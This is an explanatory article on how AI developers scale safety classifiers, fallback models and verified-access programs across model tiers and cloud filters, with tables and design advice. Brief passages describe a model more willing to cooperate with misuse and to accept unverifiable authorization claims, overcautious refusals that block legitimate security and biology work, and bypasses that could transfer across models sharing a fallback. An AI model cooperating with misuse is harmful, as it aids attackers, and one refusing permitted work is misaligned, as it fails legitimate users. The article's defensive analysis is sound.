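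The formula also assumes that only a good answer can do harm. For someone with an eating disorder, a careless answer may be the dangerous one, and a weak tier may give more careless answers. Pogorelec writes that Anthropic found remaining weaknesses in how Haiku 5.5 handles conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and that the company advises developers to add their own safeguards. In this area, scaling protection by capability could mean giving the small tier more of it.

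### Which Claude models have which classifiers

Anthropic says in its documentation that it sets safeguards for each model and policy category according to the model's capability. It lists six models whose classifiers can decline a request: Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Some older models have narrower safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes automatic blocking of some cybersecurity requests on both tiers.

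The practice has spread downward. When Anthropic launched Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, only Opus had real-time classifiers against weapons requests, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. By October 2026, even the smallest current tier had filters for chemical and biological weapons. The table shows how the current models differ in two categories:

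| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Flagged requests go to an Opus model | Broad filters that also restrict some research |
| Opus 5.5 | Same policy as Opus 5, with a wider safety margin | Same broad filters as Fable |
| Opus 5 | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 | Narrower filters aimed at weapons |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Similar to the most capable models; flagged requests go to Sonnet 5 | Same as Opus 5 |
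| Haiku 5.5 | Lighter than Sonnet 5.5's; no built-in fallback | Same as Opus 5 |

In biology, Anthropic applies some filters to every tier and varies others by capability. It treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as all able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so all three have filters against such requests. Developing a new weapon takes rarer expertise. Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are much less capable of this than Opus 5.5, partly because they struggle with long, open-ended research. It therefore doesn't give those two models the broader filters, which would also block legitimate biology research.

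There is less evidence behind these decisions for the smallest tier. Anthropic used only automated tests to measure Haiku 5.5's ability to help with known weapons, without the human experts and participants it sometimes uses, because the model is not at the frontier. This saves effort where the risk is probably lower, but leaves more uncertainty.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) says that the model is the first Sonnet with cyber safeguards and fallbacks like those of Anthropic's most capable models, because its cyber abilities are comparable to those of Opus 5. Constantin notes that it is also the first Sonnet with classifiers against attempts to extract its reasoning.

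Haiku 5.5 has lighter cyber safeguards than Sonnet 5.5. They permit more kinds of defensive work but still block penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system to find its weaknesses. By the arithmetic above, this block turns away many legitimate users for each usable attack it prevents. Anthropic still made the safeguards stricter than Haiku 4.5's. This is consistent with Haiku 5.5 being better than Haiku 4.5 at finding flaws and writing exploits, though it remains far behind the larger tiers.

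A developer can apply the same policy more strictly to one model than to another. Anthropic writes that the cyber safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 enforce the same policy, but that Opus 5.5 temporarily has a wider safety margin while the company works to reduce false positives. A security engineer who reads the policy will know what both models are meant to allow, but will have more requests blocked by mistake on Opus 5.5. The two models' biology filters differ in policy as well, so a virologist has to learn separate rules for each model.

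OpenAI also considers capability when it sets safeguards, at least at the top of its range. GPT-5.5 Pro uses extra computing in parallel to answer harder questions. OpenAI generally relies on the ordinary GPT-5.5's safety results for Pro too, but according to the system card, as quoted by the blog 4o4-ai, it evaluates Pro separately where the extra computing could change the risks or the "appropriate safeguards posture". A tier's capability depends partly on how much computing it uses for each answer, so a developer who lets users raise that amount should choose the threshold based on the highest amount allowed.

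### Different safeguards for different users

The clearest departure from uniform treatment is between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same abilities. They launched on the same day in June 2026 with the same specifications and prices. Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests, and Mythos 5 does not, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, its program for selected organizations. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports that the initial users were a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure.

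Choosing the users reduces N in the formula instead of m. If one in 10,000 requests from the public is forbidden but only one in a million from a vetted group, the same classifier prevents a hundredth as much harm per request from the vetted group. It also blocks far more of that group's legitimate work than of the public's, because defending a system often requires attacking it first.

Removing the classifiers leaves other safeguards in place. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring among its safeguards for Fable 5. The access controls have to be strict because the model may be easy to persuade. In its system card for the later version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization it could not check.

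Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for classifiers that block less. The program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three, starting with the models Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic does not offer the program on the free plan, so a student with a free account has to use the public classifiers. A similar program exists for organizations in the life sciences.

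The older article on Opus and Sonnet safeguards puts ransomware and mass data theft in a prohibited category because such work is almost always malicious. Anthropic blocks this work by default, and users cannot get the block adjusted through the self-service application.

Safeguards may also treat ordinary accounts differently. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the company is refining its safeguards partly by using "trust signals". Two people could then send the same prompt to the same tier and get different results. This may spare reliable users some mistaken blocks, but it makes the product harder to predict, and an auditor would have to test several kinds of account.

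### One filter for many vendors' models

A company that uses models from several vendors usually cannot change the vendors' classifiers, but it can put its own filter in front of all the models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell such a filter with their cloud services. As of 2025, they differed in what was on by default and in how a company could make one policy mandatory:

| Service | On by default? | How to enforce one policy | What customers can relax |
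|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | No | Reject calls that do not use the required filter | Any category or its strength |
| Azure content filters | Yes | Assign the same filter to every deployed model | Severity limits; turning filters off needs approval |
| Google Model Armor | No | Set a minimum for the whole organization | Confidence levels, down to that minimum |

Bedrock Guardrails lets a customer set the strength of filters for categories such as hate and violence, and forbid chosen topics, words and kinds of personal data. A program normally specifies the filter each time it calls a model, so a programmer could leave it out. To prevent this, an administrator can write an access rule that rejects any call without the company's chosen filter. The same filter can check text for models that run outside Amazon's cloud.

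Microsoft Azure's default filter checks prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocks content it rates as medium or high severity. Customers can make the filter stricter or set it to block only high-severity content on their own, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn filtering off. Because customers assign a filter to each deployed model, two tiers in the same company can have different settings unless somebody checks.

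Model Armor falls between the other two. Teams write their own templates, which specify what to look for and how confident the filter must be before it acts. An administrator can set minimum requirements for an organization, a folder or a single project, and templates created there must meet them. This lets a strong tier have a stricter filter than the company requires and prevents any tier from having a weaker one.

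None of these filters adjusts to the model it is used with, so a tiny model and a frontier one get the same setting unless the customer changes it. Few customers can measure how dangerous each model would be without safeguards.

A cloud filter also leaves the vendors' own classifiers in place, so only the filter's decisions are uniform across models. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* includes an example showing that Fable 5 on Bedrock can still refuse a request under Anthropic's usage policy. Suppose the company's filter blocks 1% of harmless requests and the classifier on one vendor's model blocks another 0.5%. Users of that model would have about 1.5% of their harmless requests blocked, compared with 1% for users of a model with no classifier of its own, even if the company set the same policy for both.

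### How fallback makes tiers alike

Sending flagged requests to the same fallback model can make tiers behave alike even when their classifiers differ. Anthropic says that cybersecurity requests flagged on Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8. AWS also uses Opus 4.8 in its example of retrying a request that Fable 5 has refused.

Biology questions on subjects such as virology go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, which answers them itself because it has no fallback for them. A virologist who chose Opus 5.5 and one who chose Opus 5 may therefore get answers from the same model. These answers share a tone, a level of accuracy and a set of trained refusals, none of which a shared classifier can provide.

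If all tiers are meant to be treated uniformly, a user who gets an answer by switching to a more lenient tier has found a gap. In Anthropic's approach, the product itself switches to a model whose answers Anthropic considers less dangerous, so the request still goes through, but with a lower u.

Models that share a fallback model also share its weaknesses. A technique that gets past Opus 4.8's safeguards could work for flagged requests from every model that relies on it. If Opus 4.8 is overcautious about a subject, users of all those models will get the same needless refusals. The developer therefore has to test the fallback model as carefully as the models customers choose.

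The tiers also differ in what happens after a request is flagged. Sonnet 5.5 falls back to Sonnet 5 instead of an Opus model, and Haiku 5.5 has no built-in fallback. Fallback can also depend on where the customer runs the model. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, can use built-in fallback only through Anthropic's own interface. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning, according to its documentation. The same flagged request could therefore get an answer from Opus on one platform and a refusal on another.

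### What to hold constant and what to scale

Anthropic's cybersecurity rules offer a starting point. They distinguish prohibited requests, dual-use requests of high or low risk, and benign ones. The safeguards respond differently to each kind, as SecurityBrief UK reports, and on Fable 5 the classifiers block both prohibited and high-risk requests. A developer with several tiers can extend the idea by asking how much harm depends on the model's ability and how many legitimate users a block would affect:

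| Kind of request | Example | Across tiers | For verified users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always malicious | Ransomware | Same rule and threshold | No exception |
| Harmful from any model | Threatening letters | Same rule and threshold | No exception |
| Legitimate work that resembles misuse and takes skill | Testing an exploit, virology | Same rule, stricter threshold on stronger tiers | Fewer blocks |
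| Signs that the user is at risk | Self-harm, eating disorders | Same rule, more support on weaker tiers | No difference |

Every tier should block requests for ransomware, even though a weak tier would write it badly. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for it, so blocking it everywhere affects few legitimate users and saves the developer from estimating each tier's ability. Work that only resembles misuse is different, because each unnecessary block on a weak tier stops someone like the security student from doing legitimate work.

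For the requests it scales, the developer should measure u on each tier with the safeguards off, over repeated attempts and at the highest computing setting users can choose. If u is similar across tiers, they should have the same threshold. If it differs widely, the developer should move the threshold on one shared classifier rather than train a second one, since the written policy and most of the audit then stay the same. The notice users see should also stay the same, and name the tier whose setting caused the block.

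The measurements must be repeated for each release, and a developer may release a new small model before it has finished testing it. Until testing is finished, the model should have the stricter setting. Anthropic took this approach with Opus 4 in 2025, applying stronger safeguards when it had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out.
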